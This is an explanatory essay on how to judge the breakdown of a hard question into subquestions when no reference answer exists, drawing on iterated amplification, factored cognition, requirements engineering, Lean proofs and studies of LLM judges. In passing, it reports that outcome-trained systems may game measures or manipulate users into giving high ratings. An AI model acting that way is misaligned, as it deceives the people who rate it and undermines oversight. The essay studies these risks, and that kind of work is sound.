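# Judging how a hard question is broken down when no reference answer exists

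## Why a breakdown may have to be judged without knowing the answer

A decomposition of a question is a set of smaller questions, or subquestions, together with a rule for combining their answers into an answer to the original. For example, an engineer can estimate the cost of a bridge by estimating labour, steel and land separately and adding up the figures. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers care about decomposition because they would like AI systems to help with questions too large for any one person to answer or check. Splitting such a question into checkable pieces is one way to keep people in charge of the result, but someone still has to judge whether the pieces are the right ones.

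The proposer offers a decomposition, and the judge decides whether it is good. Either can be a person or an AI system. Judging is fairly easy when there is a reference answer (also called ground truth), which is an answer or a model decomposition already known to be right. The judge can collect answers to the subquestions, apply the combining rule and check whether the result matches, or can compare the proposed decomposition with the model one. Without a reference answer, the judge needs some other basis for approving a decomposition.

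Suppose a doctor wants to know whether iron tablets would help a tired patient. An AI assistant proposes four subquestions. Does she lack iron? Do tablets raise iron levels in patients like her? Does raising iron reduce tiredness? Do the side effects outweigh the benefit? The combining rule is to recommend the tablets if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no.

This breakdown leaves out what is causing the deficiency, though most people would accept it. If the patient is bleeding slowly from the gut, she may lose iron as fast as the tablets supply it, or the tablets may improve her blood count just enough to hide a condition that needs its own treatment. All four answers can be correct and the advice still bad, so the decomposition is not sound (correct answers to its subquestions do not guarantee a correct final answer). Prescribing the tablets and waiting would not be much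 of a test either, since she might feel better because she has started sleeping properly, or even while the bleeding continues.

### Where reference answers are missing

Long-range forecasts are hard to check because their outcomes take years to arrive. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, discuss how one might train an AI system to compare two designs for a public transit network. Training it to imitate human judgements would copy their flaws, and data on how transit systems actually perform arrives after a ten-year delay. A judge who waited for that data would learn whether the decomposition was good only long after the city had built the network.

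Policy choices have the same delay, and even the eventual outcome is a poor guide to whether the choice was right, because a government that adopts one policy never sees what the rejected one would have done. The answer also depends on values. In the transit example, a person who has good estimates of cost, usefulness and risk must still decide how much of one to trade for another, which can't be settled by measurement.

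New research almost by definition has no reference answers. The usual substitute is other experts' opinion, which is less consistent than outsiders tend to assume. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which in 2014 and 2021 sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues avoided relying on such committees by giving AI agents the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, then asking that paper's authors to grade the result. This method requires someone to have already worked on the question for months.

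Lacking a reference breakdown is a separate problem from lacking a reference answer, and it occurs even where results are easy to check. Embodied Agent Interface's *Subgoal Decomposition*, the documentation for a test of AI planners that control simulated robots, notes that no reference subgoals exist and that there are always several ways to reach a goal. For example, a robot can wash clothes by hand or in a machine. The testers work around this by searching for actions that achieve each subgoal and running them in a simulator, but the doctor has no simulator of her patient.

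### Iterated amplification

The problem in its present form comes largely from iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in the same 2018 paper. Machine-learning systems learn from a training signal, such as a label or a score. A program can supply the signal for the game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. For tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network, neither can. Iterated amplification is meant to build a signal for these tasks from the signals for smaller ones.

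The method alternates between two steps. In the amplify step, a human expert, H, receives a question and asks an AI system, X, a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next. H then writes a final answer. H assisted by several copies of X should do better than X alone. More generally, amplification means making a solver or a judge more capable by letting them delegate subquestions. In the distil step, the developers train X to predict H's final answer directly from the original question, without subquestions. The improved X then assists H in the next amplify step.

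At first X answers at random and H is effectively working alone. X then learns the simple answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, names two assumptions behind it. The first is that a person can do very small instances of the task, such as saying whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The second is that a person can identify the smaller parts that make up a given piece of the task. OpenAI's example splits "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A hurried proposer tends to forget items like the last one, as the iron-tablet proposer forgot bleeding.

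Nothing in the procedure would catch the omission. Christiano and colleagues explain that there is no outside measure of a good answer; the standard is implicit in how the human chooses subquestions and combines the subanswers. So if H doesn't ask about the cause of the deficiency, X learns to reproduce the resulting advice. In the next round, X gives that advice as a subanswer to a larger question, perhaps how a clinic should treat all its tired patients. The developers also train a second model to imitate H's decompositions, which saves H time, but that model is likely to copy any omission H makes consistently. Distillation then discards the subquestions, so a later reader of X's answer can't look over the four that H asked and notice that a fifth is missing.

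Ordinary mistakes in answering also spread, for the simpler reason that the top answer depends on many lower ones. Suppose the top question needs four correct subanswers and each of those needs four more. If the assistants get 95 per cent of the lowest questions right, independently of one another, all sixteen will be right only about 44 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a much smaller effect in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each additional level. Asking twice can reveal random mistakes, but an assistant who works through the same four subquestions twice will miss the bleeding both times.

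The paper responds to worries about decomposition by arguing that it need not be efficient. If subanswers help "at all", the human with assistants will outperform a single assistant, and X will have something to learn from. This addresses wasteful decompositions but does less for misleading ones. The four iron questions probably do beat a snap guess on average, and training could keep improving X by that standard without narrowing the gap.

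Their experiments, as they acknowledge, shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program replaced the human, so the decompositions were correct by construction. The training loop itself did work well. X learned almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the other system needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

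### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took up that question. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has only 15 minutes. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own. Factored cognition refers to arrangements like this, in which many small and mostly independent contributions add up to sophisticated thinking. Ought later tried some of these arrangements with human participants.

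In the version that Ought presented in a May 2018 talk, each participant sees one question, whatever came with it, and the answers to any subquestions they ask, but not the rest of the tree. This isolation makes the reasoning explicit enough to record and imitate, but it also makes a bad decomposition more harmful. A helper who receives only the words of the subquestion has no reason to think "patients like her" covers the bleeding, though a doctor who has met the patient might read it that way, since patients who bleed respond differently to tablets.

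In the talk, the speaker judged that finding the right decomposition for one task is substantially harder than the task itself. The task was to work out the meaning of sentences without relying on a reader's own understanding of the language. The speaker proposed asking the system what approach to take to a question, then asking for the result of taking it. With a larger budget for the first request, the approach could change radically. Somebody must still choose among the approaches the system proposes. The speaker also thought simple imitation would not be enough for the distil step, and expected that step to need tools that let the overseer examine the trained system's internals. These tools might recover some of what distillation loses.

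### Supervising process and supervising outcomes

Judging a breakdown without knowing the answer is a case of a more general problem that Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought described in 2022. They distinguished outcome-based systems, which developers adjust as a whole until the final results score well, from process-based systems, which rest on task decompositions that people can understand and have their individual steps supervised directly. If nobody can observe how well something works, they argue, the main way left to judge it is to check whether its structure is right. Their example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers trusted it because its deployment plan and its modules were well understood, even though they could not watch a hundred earlier copies unfold in space.

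Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer process because it extends to tasks without outcome data, such as long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. It also gives an AI system less opportunity to game the measure by making things look good to whoever checks the result. They concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that in computer vision and language processing, systems with hand-designed structure lost to systems without it. This is a strong argument for using a trustworthy metric where one exists, but it has little force for a ten-year forecast that someone must act on this week.

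The designer of a process-based system can fix the decomposition in advance, or the system can produce it as it goes. "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all," they write. If decomposition is a subtask, it needs supervision too, and nobody can supervise it by its outcome when the question has no reference answer.

Their own example happens to show how easy it is to miss a gap. Their procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements is to clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that are biased or concern the wrong population, and summarise the rest. They call it "far from a great process", and it has no step for finding out why the person's iron might be low.

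### Why the question matters in 2026

AI systems now improve fastest where a program can check their work. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation that reinforcement learning (training by reward) works efficiently only with automatic feedback, which is available for code and mathematics but mostly not for writing and consulting. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Judging a decomposition without a reference answer is an open-ended task.

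Part of their evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote. AI agents had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each of two unpublished research questions. They completed all the engineering, but the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions that closely mirrored the experts' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. In these cases, a plan that resembled an expert's was not enough to produce an acceptable paper. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading a machine, though a second model given one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

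The evaluation organisation METR has since found something similar with different tasks. It published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is close to what a judge of decompositions does, so for now an AI judge is hardly a safe default on questions of this kind.

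A judge without a reference answer has three main methods. The doctor can compare the proposed breakdown with how she would have split the iron question herself, and score it by how similar it is. She can do a principle check, which tests the proposal against stated criteria, such as whether each subquestion can be answered and whether anything that could change the advice is missing. Or she can use search, where she or an AI system generates many breakdowns, gives each an approval score (a rating made before any outcome is known) and keeps the highest-scoring one, hoping that one of them mentions bleeding and that she recognises why it matters.

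## What it means for a breakdown to be sound

A decomposition consists of subquestions q1 to qn and a rule g that combines their answers. It is sound if, in every situation consistent with background knowledge, applying g to the true sub-answers gives the true final answer. In the iron example, n is 4, and g returns "take the tablets" for yes, yes, yes, no and "don't" for anything else. The doctor hasn't yet ruled out slow bleeding, so the decomposition is unsound if g gives a bleeding patient bad advice in even one possible situation, even if this patient turns out to be fine.

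A quick way to expose this kind of failure is to look for two situations that share every sub-answer but need different final answers. A patient who is bleeding and a patient who eats too little iron can both produce the answers yes, yes, yes, no. Any rule that uses only those four answers must treat the two patients alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. The breakdown is incomplete, meaning that it omits something that can change the final answer, and it needs another question. A complete breakdown can still be unsound if the rule is bad, for example if it recommends tablets whenever any of the first three answers is yes, but a bad rule is much easier to fix than an incomplete breakdown.

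Soundness is separate from whether the sub-answers are right. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples and reports low iron in a patient who has plenty, even a perfect breakdown leads to bad advice. Meanwhile, the unsound four-question version gives good advice to a patient whose only problem is her diet. So a good result is weak evidence of a sound breakdown, and a bad result may come from a laboratory error. Soundness depends only on the questions, the rule and the background knowledge, so a judge with no reference answer can in principle assess it before anyone has answered the questions.

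Under this definition, whether a breakdown is sound depends on background knowledge. If a specialist examined the patient's gut last week and found nothing, most of the situations involving bleeding are ruled out, and the same four questions come much closer to being sound. Strict soundness is also very hard to achieve in medicine, where some rare disease can be an exception to almost any rule. In practice, a judge will probably accept a breakdown that works in nearly all situations, weighted by how likely they are and how much harm a mistake would do.

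### What else a judge wants

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. If the only subquestion is the original question, "Should she take iron tablets?", and g returns its answer, the breakdown is sound and complete but useless. The subquestions must also be easier than the original for whoever will answer them, and they must not be circular. Circularity is usually less obvious than in this example. Suppose the doctor asks whether low iron is causing the tiredness, and her assistant proposes to find out by seeing whether the patient would improve on iron. This repeats the original question one level down in different words.

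A judge also cares how well the breakdown tolerates wrong sub-answers and how much work it takes to answer. These aims conflict. "What is causing the deficiency?" closes the gap in the iron example, but it may well be harder than the doctor's original question, and answering it could require a hospital appointment. The tiredness might also come from her thyroid, poor sleep or depression. A complete breakdown needs a question about each, and every extra question takes time and adds a chance of error. The doctor could combine them all into "Is there any other reason not to give her iron?", which is short and complete but nearly the same as the original question.

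*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the value of a decomposition that takes planning time into account. It studies route-finding on a graph, a set of places joined by links, where a decomposition is a set of subgoals to travel through. The value of heading for a subgoal is minus the number of steps in the route, minus the time spent planning it, averaged over the routes the planning method might produce. For each trip, the planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value. The value of the decomposition is that total averaged over all the trips a person might need to make.

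One everyday example is walking from work to the post office by way of a familiar café. Suppose the direct route has 8 steps and takes 40 units of planning, while the café route has 10 steps and takes 15. If each step and each unit of planning subtracts one point, the direct route scores −48 and the café route −25, so the café route is better even though it is longer.

Correa and colleagues tested the theory on 806 people, using 30 graphs drawn from a set of 11,117. The theory fitted people's responses better than rival theories of ideal decomposition did, but a rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many shortest routes, fitted them even better. The theory justifies this rule as an approximation that takes little computation, so people may get most of the benefit without doing the full calculation.

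The value of a subgoal also depended on the search method. Aiming first for the midpoint of the route sped up a methodical search that explores outward from the start, but it slowed down a random walk, which would often have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint. A judge therefore can't rate how much work a breakdown will take without knowing who or what will answer it. We can learn less about soundness from the study, since any path that reaches the goal in these tasks is correct.

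### The arithmetic of error

Suppose the final answer can be right only if every sub-answer is right, and each sub-answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all n sub-answers are right is 0.95^n, which is about 60 per cent for ten sub-answers and about 36 per cent for twenty. For all twenty to be right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

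Errors do less harm when they occur together. Suppose each of ten answers is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the errors always share one cause, such as a mislabelled file, the whole set is right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors never coincide, the figure falls to 50 per cent, because the ten error rates add up. The combining rule can also give the right result despite some mistakes. The iron rule advises against tablets after a single unfavourable answer, so if the patient has normal iron and would also suffer bad side effects, a mistake about only one of these doesn't change the advice.

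Building redundancy into g, by putting each subquestion to three helpers and taking the majority answer, helps a great deal. If the helpers' mistakes are independent, the majority answer to a yes-or-no subquestion is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong, so it is right about 99.3 per cent of the time.

| Subquestions | All right, one helper each | All right, majority of three on each |
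|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 93% |
| 20 | 36% | 86% |
| 50 | 8% | 70% |

Voting on each subquestion takes three times as many answers, and it matters where the voting happens. With ten subquestions, the same thirty answers could instead make up three complete runs through the breakdown, followed by a vote on the final answer. Each run is free of mistakes only 60 per cent of the time. If any mistake spoils a run, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, far short of the 93 per cent from voting on each subquestion, which catches errors before they combine.

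All this assumes that the helpers make different mistakes. Three copies of one AI model may make the same mistakes, in which case voting is hardly better than taking a single answer. Voting also can't fix an unsound breakdown.

### Goal refinement

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to do, has a precise version of soundness. One of its standard examples, which van Lamsweerde uses in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, is a dispatch system that must get an ambulance to the scene within 14 minutes of a reported incident. The engineer splits this goal into allocating an ambulance, mobilising it once allocated, and getting it to the scene once mobilised. Alongside the subgoals sits a list of domain properties, which are facts about the world that hold however the software behaves. The split is correct if it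 meets three conditions:

- Completeness: the subgoals and domain properties together guarantee the goal.
- Consistency: the subgoals and domain properties don't contradict one another.
- Minimality: without any one of the subgoals, the guarantee fails.

A breakdown of a question is sound if it is complete, meaning that if all the parts hold, the whole must hold too. The parts must also be consistent, because in logic a contradiction implies everything. For example, subgoals that required an ambulance to be in two places at once would meet the completeness condition for any goal. Minimality avoids waste, because every unneeded subgoal becomes an unneeded piece of software.

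Engineers can partly automate the check with a solver, a program that looks for ways to make a set of logical statements true together. They use it to search for a sequence of events in which every subgoal and domain property holds but the goal still fails. Any such sequence is a counterexample, like the bleeding patient, and van Lamsweerde notes that it may suggest the missing subgoal. The solver only examines sequences up to a length that the user sets, so finding none is weaker than a proof. A theorem prover can supply the proof, but it needs an expert to run it and gives no real clue when it fails. For an informal question, the judge has to look for counterexamples by hand, usually with the help of stated principles.

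The guarantee is only as reliable as the list of domain properties. In van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, a train's doors must stay closed while it is moving, and the software is responsible for keeping them closed while its *measured* speed is above zero. The second achieves the first only if the speed sensor is accurate, which the door software can't ensure. The iron breakdown has a similar hidden assumption, that the patient will take the tablets. It could also pass the completeness condition if someone added a false domain property, such as "low iron always comes from poor diet". A formal check therefore moves part of the judging to the background assumptions, which other people can at least read and dispute. Mistakes in these assumptions are common. Van Lamsweerde describes missing requirements and assumptions as the major cause of software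 failure, and attributes many of them to a natural tendency to imagine an ideal system.

Goal models also allow alternatives, which are a different kind of redundancy. The dispatcher can mobilise the ambulance by fax or by phone, and only one of them has to get through. If each does so 95 per cent of the time, independently, at least one does so 99.75 per cent of the time. Having two methods helps less with a factual question, because when they disagree g still has to select one of the answers.

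Van Lamsweerde distinguishes "soft" goals, which a system can satisfy more or less well but never definitively. The three conditions don't apply to these goals, which engineers use to compare options. The question of whether side effects outweigh a benefit seems soft in this sense, as do most policy questions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Soundness is easiest to check in formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, with a checker that verifies every logical step. A mathematician can state ten lemmas (intermediate results), write "sorry" in place of each proof, and derive a theorem from them. Lean checks the derivation and flags every statement with a missing proof. Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems shows this warning on unproved theorems. Once the derivation passes the check, the breakdown is known to be sound, even though nobody has proved any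 of the lemmas. If a lemma later turns out to be false, the theorem may still be true for other reasons, so g should return "not shown" instead of "false".

This separation lets mathematicians, or machines, build enormous breakdowns. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each theorem had an independent 99.99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 5 per cent. A proof that long is usable only because a program checks every theorem. Human checking is slower and less certain. After Andrew Wiles presented his original proof in June 1993, several mathematicians examined it for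 two months before one of them asked a question that revealed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that members of the group helped to build. It keeps a shared graph of theorem statements linked by proofs, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. The graph has no loops, so no theorem can support itself. In an excerpt from Claude's reasoning that Anthropic released, the model addresses soundness first, working out that one result is "true given g4 + classification", where both names refer to other results. It then turns to these sub-answers, checking g4 by algebra and asking separately whether the classification is true.

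Axiom Math, a start-up, has formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages in which most results build on earlier ones. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company gave its agents only a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks. The formalisation runs to about 16 million lines of Lean. Because a checker verified that each result followed from the ones it relied on, nobody had to approve a full plan in advance.

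People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. For a recent proof about Yang-Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the AI's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Sound Lean code can also differ from the paper published with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch for the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does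 solve the problem, but Lean had not checked the paper's argument, so the code did not show that the argument was correct.

Ordinary questions have no such checker, partly because they have no agreed starting point. The Fermat proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms, while nobody has written down everything a doctor may assume. A doctor also usually can't prove that a list of possibilities, such as the causes of tiredness, is complete. The same is true of the chemists' list of elements. In an interview with Plus Magazine, the mathematician Ronald Solomon compares that list with the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Chemists don't try to prove that they have found every element, but mathematicians did prove that their list of groups was complete, in about 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles.

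Ordinary reasoning also differs from proof in that adding a premise can undo a conclusion the earlier premises supported. Adding "she is bleeding" to the four iron answers, for example, may reverse the advice even though all four are still correct. A checker for such questions would have to know which further facts matter, which is what the judge is unsure about.

### Whether a good breakdown exists and whether anyone can find it

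Rafael Harth's model of factored cognition deals with this by treating the link between the parts and the whole as one more claim to verify. An explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s1 to sn, followed by the statement that s1 to sn imply s. For the iron question, the fifth item is "these four answers imply that she should take the tablets." A critic can dispute this item like any other, and should do so here.

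Harth rates each statement by how hard it is for a particular person to verify, on a scale where 1 is the most that person can manage. Level 0 contains every statement with a difficulty of 1 or less. Level 1 adds the statements that can be explained using only level 0 statements, level 2 adds those that can be explained using only level 1 statements, and so on. An answer far too hard to check directly may still appear at a higher level, such as level 6.

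The main theorem concerns an idealised debate. One AI system gives an answer and an explanation, a second picks a statement from the explanation, and the first either explains that statement in turn or stops. When it stops, a human judge tries to verify the last statement picked, and the first system wins if the judge succeeds. If both systems are as capable as possible, the first can win with a true answer exactly when that answer appears at some level. The proof goes from lower levels to higher ones. A statement at level 3 has an explanation whose parts are all at level 2 or below, so if the first system can win a debate about any of those parts, it can win a debate about the whole statement.

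This result is about whether a good breakdown exists, not whether a solver can find it. The first debater already knows the answer and can search every possible explanation for the easiest one. Someone still trying to answer the question, like the human in iterated amplification, has neither advantage. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many prime numbers becomes easy once you ask whether every finite list of primes leaves one out. If you multiply the listed primes together and add one, no prime on the list divides the result. Many people who don't know the proof would never think to ask that question. Or suppose a question has a million possible explanations, only one of them easy, and a solver has time to look at a hundred chosen at random. The solver has a one in ten thousand chance of finding the easy one.

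Harth suspects that finding the breakdown may take most of the effort, because people ask better questions as they learn. In a rough version of the argument, each answered subquestion increases the solver's understanding by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 10 per cent, ten answers multiply understanding by about 2.6 and fifty by about 117. A helper with only 15 minutes can't ask many questions, and can't easily pass on half-formed understanding to the next helper. Asking someone else which questions to ask may not help much either, if they too would have to alternate slowly between asking and answering to work that out.

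A large enough tree of helpers might find good breakdowns by brute force, but only if somebody can recognise a good breakdown when it turns up. The size of the tree may not be the obstacle. If each helper consulted two others, a tree a hundred layers deep would contain about 10³⁰ helpers, far too many to hire, but about a hundred rounds of amplification and distillation might approximate it if little went wrong in each round. Recognising a good breakdown is easy for the prime numbers but harder for the doctor. She would probably see at once why a question about bleeding belongs in a breakdown that includes it, but she might not notice if it were missing.

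## Comparing a breakdown with how the judge would have done it

The doctor can most easily notice a missing question by writing her own list first. She splits the iron question into subquestions without looking at the proposal, then matches those on the two lists that mean the same thing, even if the wording differs. Some will have no match. In a strict version of the method, the proposer loses marks for each of these. In a lenient version, the proposer can explain why it added or dropped a question, and loses marks only if the doctor finds the explanation unconvincing.

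Suppose she writes five subquestions and receives two proposals, each with five subquestions of which three match hers.

| Doctor's own list | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Does she lack iron? | Same | Same |
| Do tablets raise iron levels in patients like her? | Same | Same |
| Does raising iron reduce tiredness? | Same | Same |
| Do the side effects outweigh the benefit? | What is causing the deficiency? | Which brand is cheapest? |
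| Has she taken iron before? | Would the tablets upset her stomach? | Would she prefer capsules? |

A common overlap score divides the number of items two lists share by the number of different items across both. Here each proposal shares 3 questions with the judge's list, and the two lists together contain 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 different questions, so both proposals score 3/7, or about 0.43. The first includes the question that could uncover slow bleeding, while the second is padded with shopping advice. They score the same because the formula treats all unmatched items alike, whether they are mistakes or improvements. It also weights all omissions equally, so forgetting the side effects lowers the score as much as forgetting to ask whether she has taken iron before.

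Matching the questions takes judgement. If the doctor decides that an upset stomach is close enough to "side effects", the first proposal shares four questions out of six and its score rises to 0.67. A proposer who splits "Does she lack iron?" into one question about her blood count and another about her iron stores may lose a match, even though the split is more careful. The score also ignores the combining rule, so two identical lists get a perfect score even if one comes with a bad rule.

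It is hard to tell whether a score is low without a comparison, so the doctor could ask a colleague to split the same question. If two good doctors typically overlap by about 3/7, a proposal with that score is as close to her list as a colleague's would be, and she has little reason to mark it down. The score is probably most useful for pointing her to the unmatched questions. For each one, she can ask whether any answer would change her advice. For "What is causing the deficiency?", she is likely to think of bleeding, which would change her advice, so she can add the question to her own list instead of penalising the proposer.

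### Why the judge should write first

People who see a figure or an example before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the doctor reads the four-question proposal before writing her own list, she will probably write four similar questions, and she will learn very little from a high overlap.

AI judges have a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues found it in 2023 while building MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots. They had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of twenty trials. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 trials, including on questions it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out the solution before grading, with the candidates' answers still in view, cut the failures to 6, but its working often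 repeated the candidates' mistakes. When GPT-4 first answered each question separately and then graded with its own answer as a reference, it failed 3 times. With so few trials, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be luck. The repeated mistakes are better evidence that seeing a candidate's answer first harms the judge's grading.

### Training a model to reproduce expert breakdowns

In training, the judge's breakdown serves as the target. In the iterated amplification experiments, Christiano and colleagues recorded each question the decomposer worked through, along with every subquestion, every subanswer and the final answer. They trained a second model to predict each of the decomposer's subquestions from everything recorded before it, and then the final answer. Because the assistant supplying the subanswers kept improving, the second model needed continual updates to keep predicting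 the decomposer's responses accurately.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describe a version in which one model learns both to answer tasks and to break them down. The model learns the answers to the easiest tasks from a supplied set, and it learns from human demonstrations how to turn a harder task into several easier ones and combine the results. It then moves on to harder tasks by alternating the amplify and distil steps. The scheme depends on what they call a strong assumption, that people can break down every task into slightly easier ones.

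One of their examples is multiplication. The demonstrations include 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7, and a model that has learned this kind of split can work up to 384 × 19. Suppose the model proposed 8 × 20 − 8 × 3 instead. This is also correct, and some people would find it easier. But training makes only the demonstrator's version more probable, so the model would become less likely to suggest subtraction. This kind of training always applies the strict version of the method, because nobody asks the model why it did something different. That hardly matters in arithmetic, where one reliable method is enough, but it matters more when the demonstrator tends to forget an important question, such as one about bleeding.

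### Why someone might choose this method

The judge doesn't need a theory of what makes a breakdown good. A doctor with twenty years of practice can often split a problem well without being able to state the rules she follows, and a set of examples captures some of that skill. Writing down criteria, by contrast, requires anticipating what will matter.

Imitation also keeps the proposer close to behaviour that people understand. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes imitative amplification, a form of iterated amplification in which the model learns by copying the assisted human. Perfect training would lead to HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people much like the one in Ought's thought experiment. Hubinger argues that it should be possible to make this tree safe, because it contains only people and developers can control what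 they do. He accepts that these people might follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

Third, a proposer trained to match the judge's breakdown has little to gain from tricks. Other training targets can reward them. For example, Christiano and colleagues describe a system trained to maximise the satisfaction users report, which might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A proposer trained on likeness gets no credit for impressing anyone. At worst, if the matching is careless, it might borrow the doctor's wording for a question with a different meaning.

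Researchers disagree about how far this reassurance extends to very capable systems. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would put humanity at risk of extinction, and argue that each one fails. One continuing worry is that a model can behave like a particular person in every test while having learned a different aim that happens to produce the same behaviour. Arbital's *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. The essay describes the idea as more sensible than it first appears but "ultimately seriously flawed". It answers one early objection, that a person is never in the AI's situation, by imagining the user operating the AI by remote control. This objection hardly arises for breakdowns, because the doctor and the AI are both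 writing a list of questions.

### The judge's skill as a ceiling

A doctor who has never seen a patient with slow bleeding will leave it off her list of possible causes, and may then mark down a proposal that includes it. AI judges that write their own answer key have the same problem. MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 of these answers and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3, because GPT-4 had dropped a minus sign.

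They corrected these references and added 160 questions on business and finance, with answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It did this with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference.

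The results below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the analysts on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first three columns cover questions that the judge itself had answered correctly, and the last three cover questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own | Right: human | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own | Wrong: human |
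|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Writing its own reference helped every judge on questions it could already answer, but none improved on the rest. Some of the declines there are small enough to be noise, though GPT-4o's is fairly large. GPT-4o had answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly, so an average over the whole set would hide much of its decline on the questions it got wrong.

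Krumdick and colleagues also deliberately gave the judges wrong references. The judges then rejected many correct responses, which they didn't do when the reference was random, unrelated text, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than none. In a few cases a judge noticed the error and overruled the reference. Good references made up for a weak judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with better references agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written references. Who wrote the reference mattered little as long as it was correct, and GPT-4o's own answers worked nearly as well as human ones once people had checked them.

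Nobody can do that check for a question without a reference answer. Such a question also seems likely to resemble the ones the judge got wrong, where the judge's own reference did not help.

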